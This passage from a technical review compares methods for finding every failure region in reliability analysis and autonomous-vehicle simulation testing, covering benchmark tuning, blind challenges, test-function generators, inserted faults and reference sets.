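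The intervals also depend on errors at scenarios that the search has already run, so an island it hasn't sampled contributes no errors. The modified Rastrigin function is a favorable case because its islands are regularly spaced, and the large errors at each island the search finds widen the intervals around the others. If a function were smooth except for a single pocket of failures, there would be no other islands whose errors could widen the intervals around that pocket.

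Even the average guarantee requires the completed runs and the untested scenarios to be interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together. An adaptive search breaks this assumption by concentrating its runs near the limit state. The standard version guarantees 80 percent coverage, but it ended at 74 and 75 percent on the two four-branch functions. The cautious version stayed close to its guaranteed 90 percent.

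Even when it works as designed, the stopping rule can also let the search miss a region. It allows a gap of 0.001 between the two bounds, which is more than four times the probability of a straight region in the original four-branch function. The search could therefore stop while every scenario in both straight regions was still ambiguous. The rule is stricter on the modified Rastrigin function, where every island has a probability above 0.001.

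Measuring coverage requires the true score of every scenario, so a team using an expensive simulator would see only the two bounds. Jaber and colleagues suggest setting aside a small part of the evaluation budget for an independent check. That would help calibrate the intervals, but 50 extra random runs on the original four-branch function have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a failure.

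### Was the estimator to blame?

The earlier benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues points to a different cause. They built their 39 strategies by combining three kinds of surrogate model, three methods of estimating the failure probability, three rules for choosing runs and three stopping rules, leaving out incompatible combinations. They applied every strategy to all 20 problems and repeated each analysis 15 times, or ten times for one problem with 100 inputs.

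U did better than EFF overall, the reverse of the result on the modified Rastrigin function. But the strategies stopped when the estimated reliability index had narrow bounds, when it had stopped changing, or when both were true, and none stopped at U = 2.

One of the three hardest problems has two inputs, four disjoint failure regions and a failure probability of 0.000000783. Moustapha and colleagues ran the three estimators on the true performance function, without a surrogate, to find out what made the problem hard. Monte Carlo simulation failed because it was limited to ten million draws, which would contain only about eight failures. Importance sampling failed because it drew its scenarios around a single design point. Subset simulation worked. Moustapha and colleagues conclude that surrogates "were never the main cause of failure".

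The test shows that those two estimators would have failed even with a perfect surrogate. It is weaker evidence that surrogates rarely miss a region, because the study measures error in the reliability index, which barely changes when a region is missed. For the original four-branch function, missing both straight regions would raise the index from 2.84 to 2.92, an error of 2.6 percent. Moustapha and colleagues accepted any result with an error below 5 percent when they ranked strategies by the number of runs. A search with a region recall of 50 percent could therefore count as accurate.

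They also entered their best combination in a blind challenge with 27 problems, where nine research groups could submit scenarios to a server but not see the formulas. Their entry was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of the problems. This is good evidence that the method estimates failure probabilities well, but the challenge did not score which failure regions it found.

Moustapha and colleagues warn that rules based on a stable estimate tend to stop prematurely. An undiscovered region cannot change the estimate, so the estimate may settle as soon as the search has mapped the regions it has found. Such rules are still used on problems without a known answer. For example, *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), a study of power grids, chooses its runs with U and stops when recent estimates of the failure probability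 agree.

### Counting the missed regions

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, directly measured whether searches found each failure region, which earlier comparisons had left to inference. Yeh used both versions of the four-branch function and a simpler system with four flat boundaries, padded with irrelevant inputs to a total of 20 or 100. For each search, Yeh recorded whether any run came within a distance of 1 of each region's boundary, and whether the final model estimated each region's probability to within a factor of two.

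AK-MCS with the U rule left at least one region unsampled in three of 20 searches on the original four-branch function, in one of 20 on the default version and in one of 20 on the 20-input system. Its success rate on the original function was therefore at most 85 percent, but with 20 searches, the true rate of missing a region on that function could plausibly be from 3 to 38 percent.

The estimator cannot explain these misses, because every search used a population of at least a million scenarios, which would include about 260 from each straight region of the original four-branch function. The search had these candidates but never chose a run near them. Yeh's results therefore qualify the 2021 benchmark's conclusion. A good estimator is necessary, but a search can still miss a region because of its surrogate and its rule for choosing runs.

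Methods that search the continuous space instead of a fixed population varied widely in how well they covered the failure regions. When they chose one run at a time, a swarm algorithm and a genetic algorithm spread their runs across the regions, as AK-MCS did, but some other optimizers lost regions much more often. A standard gradient-based optimizer, restarted from many points to find the most informative scenario, did worst. In 59 of 60 searches on the two four-branch functions and the 20-input system, it misestimated the probability of at least one region by more than a factor of two. Its criterion gives extra weight to probable scenarios, and Yeh suggests that most restarts converged on the dominant design point.

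Across all methods, the surrogate model badly underestimated the probability of at least one failure region in 198 of 1,660 searches. All 198 also underestimated the total failure probability. In 181 of them, the search used up its evaluation budget, so the team would at least know that it had not converged. The other 17 met the stopping rule with estimates between 38 and 89 percent of the true value.

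The rule sums the predicted chances of misclassification over the population and stops the search when the sum implies a relative error below 2 percent in two consecutive rounds. Of the 487 searches it accepted, about one in 29 had a badly underestimated region. That proportion depends on Yeh's mix of methods and problems and does not carry over to a real simulator, but these cases show that a search can pass its own error check while still missing most of a region.

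### Spreading out the runs

Choosing several runs at once can prevent some of these misses. On the original four-branch function, Yeh's gradient-based method badly underestimated a region in all 20 searches when it chose one run at a time, but in none of 20 when it chose eight per round with a penalty for picking similar scenarios. Batches did not help every method. The genetic algorithm, which uses a different criterion, did well when it chose one run at a time but failed in 17 of 20 searches when it chose eight.

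Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning*, spread the runs by grouping the most doubtful scenarios with DBSCAN and running one from each cluster. They stop when the estimate stabilizes, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee convergence to the true failure probability.

Gouda, Battisti and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment*, cluster predicted failures at each stage of their sampler. They report that their method consistently identified all four regions of the four-branch function with an average of 40 runs. (The printed formula makes the origin a failure, but the reference probability matches the original version.) The published scores are the number of runs and the accuracy of the failure probability, averaged over ten searches. These averages can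 hide an occasional miss, so they do not establish that every search found all four regions.

Another of their tests uses the function with three design points that Gao and Karniadakis also studied, with z = 3. The function has two failure regions because two of the design points belong to the same one. The smaller region, where both inputs are negative, holds about 27 percent of the failure probability. Gouda and colleagues quote an earlier subset simulation result that is 26 percent too low, which suggests that the simulation missed this region. Their own method used 27 runs on average and overestimated the failure probability by 5 percent. That error is no larger than the noise in the reference value, so the method probably found both regions in most searches.

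*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025) treats refining (low |μ|) and exploring (high σ) as separate goals and identifies the scenarios with the best trade-offs between them. Established rules such as U and EFF did well on some functions and poorly on others. Rules that adjusted the balance during the search met every accuracy target within the budget, but those targets again concern the failure probability.

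Clustering and better trade-offs still depend on the surrogate showing some sign that a region may exist, which the starting runs can provide. Jaber and colleagues draw their starting runs from the operating distribution, and 20 such draws have a 9 percent chance of including a failure on the default four-branch function. The 2023 method by Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues instead spreads its first runs over a box that extends five standard deviations in each direction, where more than half of the space fails. Small pockets are still easy to miss. Twenty uniform draws from the same box have a 0.3 percent chance of hitting any particular one of the four innermost islands of the modified Rastrigin function.

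## Can a method be tuned to the known answers?

Most published comparisons reuse the same small set of public functions, so researchers know the number and location of the failure regions when they choose their settings. A method can then score well because its settings fit the benchmark, even if nobody intended to cheat.

### How the answer gets into the settings

The most direct way to tune a method to the known answers is through its number of mixture components. Kinnear and DiazDelaO reported results for improved cross-entropy at its best number of components. That number was four on the meatball function, which has four niches, two on the oscillator, which has two separate sets of failures, and one on the piecewise linear function, where the decoy contributes almost nothing. Nobody testing a real simulator could choose the number this way, because comparing the candidates requires the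 true failure probability.

In this study the choice favored a rival, so the niching method's lead is more convincing. Kinnear and DiazDelaO kept their own settings the same on every problem to avoid overfitting. But they set one constant, a minimum sampling budget for problems with few inputs, after experiments showed that smaller values did not work. If those experiments used the published test functions, the method was still partly tuned to them. Their cap of ten starting samples was also ample for problems with at most four niches.

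Gao and Karniadakis ran a rival method with two components and with four on a function with four groups of failures. They chose two because two of the groups account for most of the failure probability. They reported both results and warned that adding components can make the estimate worse, so a user can't pick a large number just to be safe.

Reporting only the best of several settings inflates a score even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose a method has ten possible settings, and each finds all the failure regions in 80 percent of searches. An author who runs 20 searches with each setting and publishes only the best result will, on average, report a success rate of 93 percent. Repeating the winning setting with new random seeds would bring the figure back to about 80 percent, but it would not correct for a setting that suits only this function.

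The choice of search box can also tune a method to the known answers. Suppose a failure region has a radius of 0.5 and is centered at (3, 3). If the box runs from −4 to 4 in both inputs, 100 uniform draws have a 71 percent chance of hitting the region at least once. If it runs from −8 to 8, the chance is 26 percent. An author who has seen a plot of the function will naturally choose the smaller box.

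An evaluator can also use the known answer to decide when to stop the search. *A deterministic global optimization using smooth diagonal auxiliary functions* (2015) describes such a stopping rule and notes that it is acceptable only on test functions. Mullins's convergence score also relies on the known answer, since it counts the samples needed to cover 90 percent of the known boundaries. Such scores measure speed fairly, but they don't test whether a method can determine on its own that it has finished, which surrogate-based methods often get wrong.

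### The Black-box Reliability Challenge

In 2019 the Dutch research organization TNO ran the Black-box Reliability Challenge to prevent this kind of tuning. In the challenge's *Introduction*, the organizers complain that earlier comparisons allowed "unrealistic exploration of the reliability problem by the analyst". Only the TNO team knew the problems. Entrants sent scenarios to a server, which held the performance functions and returned scores. The challenge ran from March to December, and Rozsas and Slobbe (2019) then published the formulas in *Repository and Black-box reliability challenge 2019*.

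The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Challenge problems* page divides the 27 problems into two sets. Set 1 had 16 problems, each with a single performance function. Set 2 had 11 system problems. For these, the server returned a score for each component and for the system, but did not return the rule that combined the component scores. Entrants could make at most 10,000 evaluations on each problem.

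Entrants could still have identified some of the problems, because many came from published papers and the input distributions were available to download. One problem has seven inputs with means that include 350, 50.8 and 3.81, so an entrant who recognized those numbers could have looked up the formula. Another, RP33, was also in the tutorial set, where entrants could evaluate it without limit. This is a minor problem compared with an open benchmark, where every entrant has the formula.

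The Black-box Reliability Challenge provides less evidence about recall than about accuracy, because entrants did not submit a list of failure regions. According to its *Server interaction* page, they submitted a reliability index and, if they wished, sensitivity factors, which give the direction of a design point. In *Results*, the organizers plotted each anonymous entrant's index against the reference value but did not provide a table of figures.

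The formulas in rprepo's collection show how much such plots could reveal. At least seven of the 27 problems have several failure regions, if regions joined only by connections of negligible probability count as separate. For each of these problems, the table gives the correct reliability index and the index that an otherwise perfect method would get if it missed the least probable region.

| Problem | Failure regions | Share of failure probability in the least probable region | Correct index | Index without that region |
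|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP35 | 2 | 27% | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| RP55 | 4 | 10% | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| RP57 | 3 | 21% | 1.91 | 2.01 |
| RP75 | 2 | 50% | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| RP89 | 2 | 50% | 2.55 | 2.78 |
| RP110 | 2 | 0.9% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| RP111 | 4 | 25% | 4.81 | 4.86 |

A missed region would be visible in a plot for RP75 or RP89 but easy to overlook for RP111. For RP110, Breitung's piecewise linear function, the index is the same to two decimals whether or not the entrant found the decoy. RP57 is the most interesting of the seven for recall because one of its regions is a disc of radius 2 surrounded by passing scenarios. The four-branch function has no enclosed region like this.

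The evaluation limit was also generous. On every problem in the table except RP110 and RP111, 10,000 random draws from the operating distribution would almost certainly hit every region. Methods can still be compared on those five problems by how few runs they need, but finding all the regions would be little evidence of a good method if it used every run allowed.

Moustapha and colleagues did best in this blind challenge, and they could not have tuned their entry to formulas they had not seen. Their 2021 benchmark is not a second independent test, because 11 of its 20 problems come from the challenge. The organizers later published the formulas, so those problems no longer provide a blind test.

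### Drawing a new problem each time

A generator avoids this problem by producing as many new functions as the evaluator wants. Researchers in global optimization, who look for the lowest point of a function, have used generators for years. They had the same difficulty as people who test vehicles, because nobody knows how many minima a function from a real application has or where they lie. *Global Search Based on Efficient Diagonal Partitions* gives this as a reason to use random classes of functions with similar properties.

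*Global Search Based on Efficient Diagonal Partitions* (2011) uses the GKLS generator, which starts with a smooth bowl and distorts it to create local minima. The user sets five values: the number of inputs, the number of minima, the depth of the lowest minimum, the radius of the area that drains into it, and the distance from that minimum to the bottom of the bowl. GKLS chooses everything else at random and produces a class of 100 functions. It also lists the position, depth and radius of every minimum in each function, as *Software for Generation of Classes of Test Functions* (2011) explains. According to *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015), the user can make a class harder by shrinking the area around the lowest minimum or moving that minimum toward the edge of the search space.

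An evaluator can turn a GKLS function f into a failure-search problem by setting g = f − c, with c below the bottom of the original bowl. Each listed minimum at or below c then lies in its own failure region, so counting these minima gives the true number of regions. The regions' probabilities have to be calculated separately, which takes little compute because f is a formula.

A generator does not prevent tuning if everyone uses the same output. The GKLS generator returns identical functions for the same input values, and many studies use the same eight classes. *Computational and Exploratory Landscape Analysis of the GKLS Generator* (2023) points out that functions with the same number in different classes can have their lowest minimum in the same place. A method tuned on one class could therefore reuse the answer on another. RERS, a contest for software-verification tools, instead generates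 new problems every year.

The choice of function family can also favor one kind of method. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) supplements nine standard problems with three functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process. Nobody can have memorized these functions, but a Gaussian process surrogate starts with nearly the right assumptions about them. An evaluator should therefore draw problems from at least two unrelated families.

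### A generator that plants spherical failures

A simple generator can plant K spherical failure regions with chosen probabilities among n standard normal inputs:

1. Draw K at random and keep it secret.
2. For each region i, draw a probability pᵢ and a distance aᵢ from the origin to the region's center.
3. Find the radius rᵢ that gives the region that probability.
4. Place the center cᵢ in a random direction, and draw again if the region touches another or contains the origin.

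The squared distance from a random scenario to a point at distance a from the origin follows a noncentral chi-square distribution. If F is its cumulative distribution function, with n degrees of freedom and noncentrality aᵢ², the radius is the solution of

F(rᵢ²; n, aᵢ²) = pᵢ

For example, with two inputs and K = 3, the generator might produce these regions:

| Region | Distance to center | Probability | Radius | Share of a box from −6 to 6 |
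|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.3% |
| B | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.59 | 0.8% |
| C | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 2.0% |

Region C is the largest but the least probable. Neither sampling from the operating distribution nor sampling uniformly from the box is a safe baseline on its own. In 10,000 draws from the operating distribution, a search would almost certainly hit A, but would hit B only 63 percent of the time and C only 10 percent. In 500 uniform draws, it would almost certainly hit C but miss A 18 percent of the time, although A holds 90 percent of the failure probability.

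The performance function can be

g(x) = min over i of sᵢ(‖x − cᵢ‖ − rᵢ)

where each sᵢ is a positive slope. Changing the slopes leaves the failures where they are but changes where the score leads. If all three slopes are 1, the score at the origin is 2.60 and falls toward A. If C's slope is 0.3 instead, the score at the origin is 1.22 and falls toward C, which becomes a decoy like the one in Breitung's function. Capping g at 0.5 would remove the guidance altogether, except close to a failure.

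Spheres work poorly with many inputs. With 100 inputs, a sphere centered at distance 3 would need a radius of about 8.2 to have a probability of 0.001, so it would contain the origin. The evaluator can instead plant each sphere in two or three randomly chosen inputs and let the others vary freely. Using different inputs for each region also makes many inputs matter, unlike the scaled sums in the niching study. The regions would overlap, but rarely. If A and B used separate inputs, both conditions would hold in only one scenario in ten million.

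The evaluator still has to choose the ranges for all these values. If every method finds every region, the problems are too easy to compare methods. IOHprofiler's *2026 Competition* addresses this by asking entrants to design 25 problems that best separate five common optimization algorithms. Problems chosen this way expose differences well, but they will exaggerate how much the choice of method usually matters.

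### Rules for a fair trial

The developers of each method should fix its settings, including the number of components, the search box and the stopping rule, before the trial. They can practice on problems from the same generator, as long as every team gets the same number of practice runs. Ideally, each team enters its own method, as in the TNO challenge, because authors rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. A rule that adjusts a setting during the search is fine if it uses only the scores the search has received.

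The organizers then draw the trial problems with a secret random seed. Keeping test problems separate from training problems is a weaker safeguard. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) trains a planner on 150 synthetic problems to choose a method of analysis, and tests it on 20 others. The test problems are new to the planner, but its developers wrote them by hand and labeled the right choice with the same rule they used in training. If an outside team drew the test problems with a secret seed, the developers would have no influence on the test set.

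Every method should have the same evaluation budget, and the organizers should record its recall at several points. Kinnear and DiazDelaO let each method run until it met its own stopping rule, so cross-entropy sometimes used more than ten times as many evaluations as niching. That is a fair way to compare methods for estimating a probability to a given accuracy, but it does not show what each method would have found in 5,000 runs. A method that stops early should keep the recall it had when it stopped.

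Some of the problems should have only one failure region, and some should have none. A method tuned to benchmarks with four regions may split a single region into several or waste runs looking for more. On a financial problem with one important niche, Kinnear and DiazDelaO's starting procedure often reported many, although later stages usually corrected the error. For a problem without failures, the generator can plant dips where the score falls to 0.1 but never reaches zero. Recall is undefined on these problems, so the organizers should instead count false reports, such as a region that a surrogate predicts but no run confirms. If a method makes no false reports on thirty such problems, that would support a claim that its false-report rate is below about 10 percent.

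The organizers should publish the result of every run, including crashes and searches that found nothing, along with the seed and the generator's code. Because the problems differ, running a method once on each of 300 problems is more informative than running it 300 times on one. Readers can then see whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on regions that are small, distant or have a misleading slope. After publication, anyone can tune a method to those 300 problems, so the next trial needs a new seed.

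## How are known failures built into a simulated scenario?

An evaluator can solve a formula for its failure regions, but a simulator gives only the outcomes of the runs made so far. To score a search on a simulator, the evaluator needs an answer key from somewhere else. There are four common sources:

| Source | Procedure | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Choose a controller simple enough to work out when it fails | Some mathematics | The controller is far simpler than real autonomy software |
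| Inserted faults | Add known errors to working software and find the scenarios they cause to fail | Easy to insert, often expensive to map | A fault may cause no failures, or several failure regions |
| Reference set | Run a dense grid or a large random sample and keep the failures | Thousands to hundreds of millions of runs | Small regions can escape the sample |
| Pooling | Combine the failures that all competing methods found | No extra runs | A region that every method missed never enters the count |

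### A controller that can be solved on paper

Suppose a vehicle is traveling at v meters per second when an obstacle comes into view d meters ahead. The controller takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared. The vehicle covers 0.5v meters before it starts to brake and v²/16 meters while braking, so the distance left when it stops is

g(v, d) = d − 0.5v − v²/16

The vehicle hits the obstacle wherever g is zero or less. It needs 35 meters to stop from 20 meters per second and 71 meters from 30. If the search space includes speeds like these and obstacles closer than the stopping distance, the failures form a single region whose boundary is known exactly.

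A simulator may not reproduce that boundary exactly. If it updates the controller ten times a second, the vehicle may react up to 0.1 seconds late and, at 20 meters per second, travel up to 2 meters farther before reacting. The evaluator should therefore check the derived boundary by running some scenarios on both sides of it. The larger problem is realism, since a controller this simple has no cameras, object tracking or route planning that could fail.

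### Two inserted faults

Inserting faults makes the same controller a harder test. Let the speed range from 10 to 20 meters per second and the distance from 40 to 100 meters. The original controller always stops in time within these limits, with at least 5 meters to spare. The evaluator then inserts two faults:

- **Late braking.** If the obstacle appears 40 to 60 meters ahead while the vehicle is traveling at 12 to 18 meters per second, the controller reacts 1.5 seconds later than usual.
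- **Early braking.** If the obstacle appears 40 to 80 meters ahead at 15 to 16 meters per second, the controller skips the check that the object is real and brakes with no delay. Where both faults are active, this one takes precedence.

With only the late-braking fault, the stopping distance is 2v + v²/16 wherever the fault is active. At 12 meters per second this is 33 meters, so the fault causes no collisions. Collisions begin at about 13.9 meters per second, and at 18 the vehicle hits any obstacle that appears within 56 meters. The failure region covers only 27 percent of the range in which the fault is active.

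The early-braking fault causes no collisions because it shortens the stopping distance. In service, the vehicle would brake for shadows, which would be a nuisance, but this performance function only measures collisions.

The result changes when both faults are present:

| Inserted faults | Failure regions | Share of the search space that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 1 | 5.4% |
| Early braking | 0 | 0% |
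| Both | 2 | 4.4% |

Early braking prevents failures at speeds between 15 and 16 meters per second, which splits the late-braking failures into two regions. The larger region lies above 16 meters per second and fills 4.0 percent of the search space, while the smaller lies between 13.9 and 15 meters per second and fills 0.36 percent.

Late braking causes both failure regions, so an evaluator who assumed one region per fault would get the right count for the wrong reason. Repairing the early-braking fault would merge the two regions and raise the share of failing scenarios from 4.4 to 5.4 percent.

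The score also does little to guide a search toward the failures. Outside the faulty ranges, g is lowest at 20 meters per second and 40 meters, so a search that follows falling scores can end up in that corner, where the vehicle stops 5 meters short of the obstacle. At 18 meters per second and 50 meters, the vehicle crashes, but at a slightly higher speed the fault is inactive and the vehicle stops with 21 meters to spare. The score falls gradually toward the failures only where late braking is active.

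### Faults in more complex software

In more complex software, the evaluator may know which line is wrong but not which scenarios will fail because of it. Most errors may be harmless. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) considers 41 kinds of error in each of the 2,400 scenes that make up a driving scenario, or 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. Its Bayesian method identified no critical faults in one scenario and about 200 in another. Those 200 were concentrated in about 21 scenes, so many different faults can be critical in the same scene.

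Inserted faults that can never cause a failure distort a score that counts faults instead of failure regions. If an evaluator inserts 20 faults and only 12 can cause a failure, a perfect search will score 60 percent.

Failures caused by inserted faults can also be hard to distinguish from those caused by the software's own faults. For *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander inserted 20 faults into the car's controller, such as misplacing a steering target or halving the range at which the car looks for road markings. But the controller already failed so often that they used only seven, which were triggered easily enough to stand out from the background failures. This made the experiment workable but removed the faults that would have been hardest to find.

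Their procedure has two features worth copying. They ran each road map seven times, with a different fault switched on each time, so one fault could not hide another. The software also recorded whether the faulty code had run, which lets an evaluator distinguish a fault the search never triggered from one it triggered without causing a failure.

The evaluator still has to match each failure to its cause. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) does this by rerunning a failed scenario with one component replaced by an ideal version, which takes the correct answer from the simulator. If the failure disappears, that component was responsible. In tests on real bugs and inserted faults, the paper's tool always identified the right component, and it identified the faulty message more than 98 percent of the time.

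To check whether an inserted fault caused a failure, the evaluator can switch the fault off and repeat the run. In the braking example, switching off late braking would remove every collision, which would show that this fault causes both failure regions. If a failure remains with every inserted fault switched off, it existed before any faults were inserted. The evaluator should add it to the answer key instead of marking the search wrong for finding it.

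### From toy problems to a runway detector

Many systems have neither a solvable controller nor inserted faults. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) knew where the failures were in their three toy problems but not in the runway detector they wanted to test.

Each toy problem has two inputs. One has a single failure region, and another, called Squares, has two separate square ones. The third fails where

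(x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)² ≤ 15

The expression on the left, Himmelblau's function, has four minima, but the problem has only three failure regions. Along the lowest path between two of the minima, the function rises no higher than 13.3, so the failures around them form a single region. A threshold of 13 would separate them and give four regions. An evaluator who counted the minima would therefore divide by four instead of three when calculating recall.

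The search fits a surrogate model to the pass and fail results. Each round, it makes one run where the surrogate is uncertain, one on a predicted boundary and one inside a predicted failure region. After 999 runs, the surrogate correctly classified at least 99.8 percent of the search space on all three problems, and its estimates of the failure probability were within 1 percent of the true values. The failures in Squares fill about 5 percent of the space, so the surrogate could hardly have been this accurate unless the search had found both squares.

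The exploratory runs were essential. With 90 runs on Squares, a version that only refined boundaries had an average error of 94 percent in the failure probability. The most likely failure it found was a tenth as likely as the one the full method found, so it probably settled on the less probable square in most searches. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4 percent, close to the full method's 3.6 percent.

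Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator and counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway. The search found 571 failures in 999 runs and estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, so random sampling would have found about six. The failures formed several separate groups. This is a good result for falsification, but nobody knows how many groups the search missed.

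The single-region toy problem can't fill this gap. Its designers based its shape on the failures they had observed in the runway detector, so it can't represent failures that the search missed. But with only two parameters to vary, a dense grid of simulator runs could have served as a reference set.

### Running a grid of scenarios

Sorokin and colleagues built a reference set of this kind for an automated parking system, using a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an object and crosses the car's path. They simulated every combination of 25 car speeds, 25 pedestrian speeds and 25 times at which the pedestrian starts walking, or 15,625 runs in all. The paper gives the running time as 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another, which is roughly 10 or 20 seconds per run. Of these runs, 558 failed under the broadest definition of failure, 90 under the middle one and 62 under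 the narrowest.

The reference set changed which search method looked better. In one search under the lenient definition, the genetic algorithm NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found only 89, so without the reference set NSGA-II would look almost five times as good. But its failures were bunched together. Averaged over ten searches, the distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure found was 0.231 units for NSGA-II and 0.073 for random search. NSGA-II found its first failure sooner under all three definitions, so it would still be the better choice for falsification.

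The researchers repeated the comparison with four smaller reference sets. Random search had a better average score than NSGA-II on every set, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Under the two stricter definitions of failure, whether NSGA-II or the swarm algorithm scored better depended on the reference set. Only 0.4 percent of scenarios fail under the strictest definition, so a grid of 1,000 runs would contain about four failures, too few to tell two similar methods apart.

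Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify that even the largest grid reached every failure region. A grid is especially likely to miss thin regions that run parallel to one of its axes. With 25 evenly spaced start times from 0 to 5 seconds, the grid includes 1.04 and 1.25 seconds but nothing between them. If the system failed whenever the pedestrian started between 1.05 and 1.24 seconds, the grid would miss all of those failures, even though they would fill 3.8 percent of the search space. A random sample of the same size would contain about 600 of them. Two of the smaller reference sets used scattered points instead of a grid, which guards against this problem.

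With five parameters instead of three, a grid with 25 values of each would need 9.8 million runs, or about three years at ten seconds per run. Sorokin and colleagues suggest using a surrogate model instead of the simulator. A surrogate may miss some of the simulator's failure regions, and the answer key would then miss them too. The evaluator can avoid this by also running the searches on the surrogate, but the benchmark then measures only how well the searches find the surrogate's failures.

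More recently, *TESTNAV* used a finite list of input disturbances, so there are no gaps between grid points. Running every combination on the list identifies all the failures among them, but misses any failure at a severity between those listed.

### How small a region can a random sample miss?

A random reference set misses regions in the same way as a random search does. The chance that N independent runs all miss a region of probability p is

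(1 − p)ᴺ

If a region has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that random runs all miss it is 90 percent after 1,000 runs, 21 percent after 15,625 and 0.005 percent after 100,000. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the evaluator needs about 3/p runs, where p is the region's probability. For a region with a probability of one in a million, that is three million runs, or almost a year at ten seconds each.

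That calculation covers only one region. If a system has ten equally small regions and the sample has a 5 percent chance of missing each, it will miss at least one about 40 percent of the time. The failures it does find don't show whether it missed a region.

The formula also shows how small a region a random reference set is likely to include. If the set contains n failures, a region needs about 3/n of the total failure probability to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in it. With 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3 percent. Only more runs can lower this limit, and when failures are rare, each additional failure can take hundreds of thousands of runs to find.

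### Hundreds of millions of simulated crossings

Wang and colleagues studied a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In their simulation, a vehicle approaches a four-way intersection from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of the four directions. The first vehicle measures the other's relative position and velocity 23 times through a noisy sensor, and each measurement has four components. A search therefore has to find combinations of 92 sensor errors that lead to a collision.

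To estimate the true distribution of failures, the researchers drew sensor errors at random for three weeks on a computer cluster. They made about 771 million runs and collected more than 1,000 collisions for each direction. The southern scenario took 707 million of those runs because only about 1.5 in a million ended in a collision.

The diffusion model starts with random sensor errors, learns from the runs in which the vehicles came closest, and generates new errors intended to bring the vehicles even closer. The comparison method is cross-entropy with a single bell-shaped distribution. The table gives the share of generated runs that ended in a collision, and the density and coverage of those collisions relative to the reference set.

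| Direction of other vehicle | Random failure rate | Diffusion: failure rate; density; coverage | Cross-entropy: failure rate; density; coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3%; 0.90; 0.80 | 0%; none; none |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48%; 0.96; 0.90 | 1.30%; 0.67; 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94%; 0.87; 0.43 | 0.69%; 0.77; 0.24 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.60%; 0.89; 0.78 | 1.38%; 0.64; 0.38 |

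The diffusion model had higher density and coverage than cross-entropy wherever both found collisions, and it was the only one to find any in the southern scenario. In the western scenario, however, its coverage was 0.43, so more than half of the reference collisions had no generated collision nearby. Its density there was 0.87, but density measures only how typical the generated collisions are, so it does not reflect the reference collisions that were missed.

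The comparison is also easy to win, because a single bell-shaped distribution can't represent several separate groups of failures well, and the study includes no version with several components. The study doesn't report how a perfect sampler would score, but an evaluator could find out by splitting the reference set in half and scoring one half against the other.

### Pooling what every method found

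When a reference set would take too many resources to build, an evaluator can run several search methods, merge the failures they find into one list of regions, and calculate each method's relative recall, which is the share of those regions it found.

Suppose a system has eight failure regions. Method A finds regions 1, 2, 3 and 4, method B finds 1, 2, 3 and 5, and method C finds 1, 2 and 6. The pool contains only six regions because no method finds 7 or 8. Relative recall, which is measured against the pool, is therefore 67 percent for A and B and 50 percent for C, while true recall is 50 percent for A and B and 38 percent for C.

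Pooling still ranks the methods correctly by the number of regions found, because they all share the same denominator. But the percentages depend on which methods are included. If a fourth method found region 7, the relative recall of A and B would drop to 57 percent, even though their own results had not changed.

The overlap between two methods can give a rough estimate of the total number of regions, and so of how many both methods missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. For A and B, this gives 4 × 4/3, or about 5.3 regions, well below the true eight. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every region is equally easy to find, but most searches find the same easy regions first.

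Pooling is least reliable when the methods share a weakness. In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's tests of the piecewise linear function with 100 inputs, cross-entropy had difficulty reaching the main region in all 100 searches. A pool built only from those searches could contain little besides the decoy, and a search that found only the decoy could then have a relative recall of 100 percent.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

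An answer key can also contain failures that the real system would never have. Some of the reference collisions that Wang and colleagues' diffusion model missed involved abnormal steering after the vehicles had collided. Missing these rare cases lowers the model's coverage slightly but is weak evidence of how well it finds the causes of collisions. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reported misbehavior caused by 34 bugs, three of which were in the driving simulator CARLA, not the driving software.

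Such artifacts can make the worse of two searches score higher. Suppose a reference set has eight groups of failures, three of which are artifacts. A search that finds all five real groups has a measured recall of 63 percent, while a search that finds only three real groups and all three artifacts has a measured recall of 75 percent.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for world models, which generate traffic scenes that respond to the vehicle's actions. The method labels each dangerous event before counting it. A valid failure must be plausible, repeatable and relevant to the driving software. An emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated road map, for example, is an artifact.

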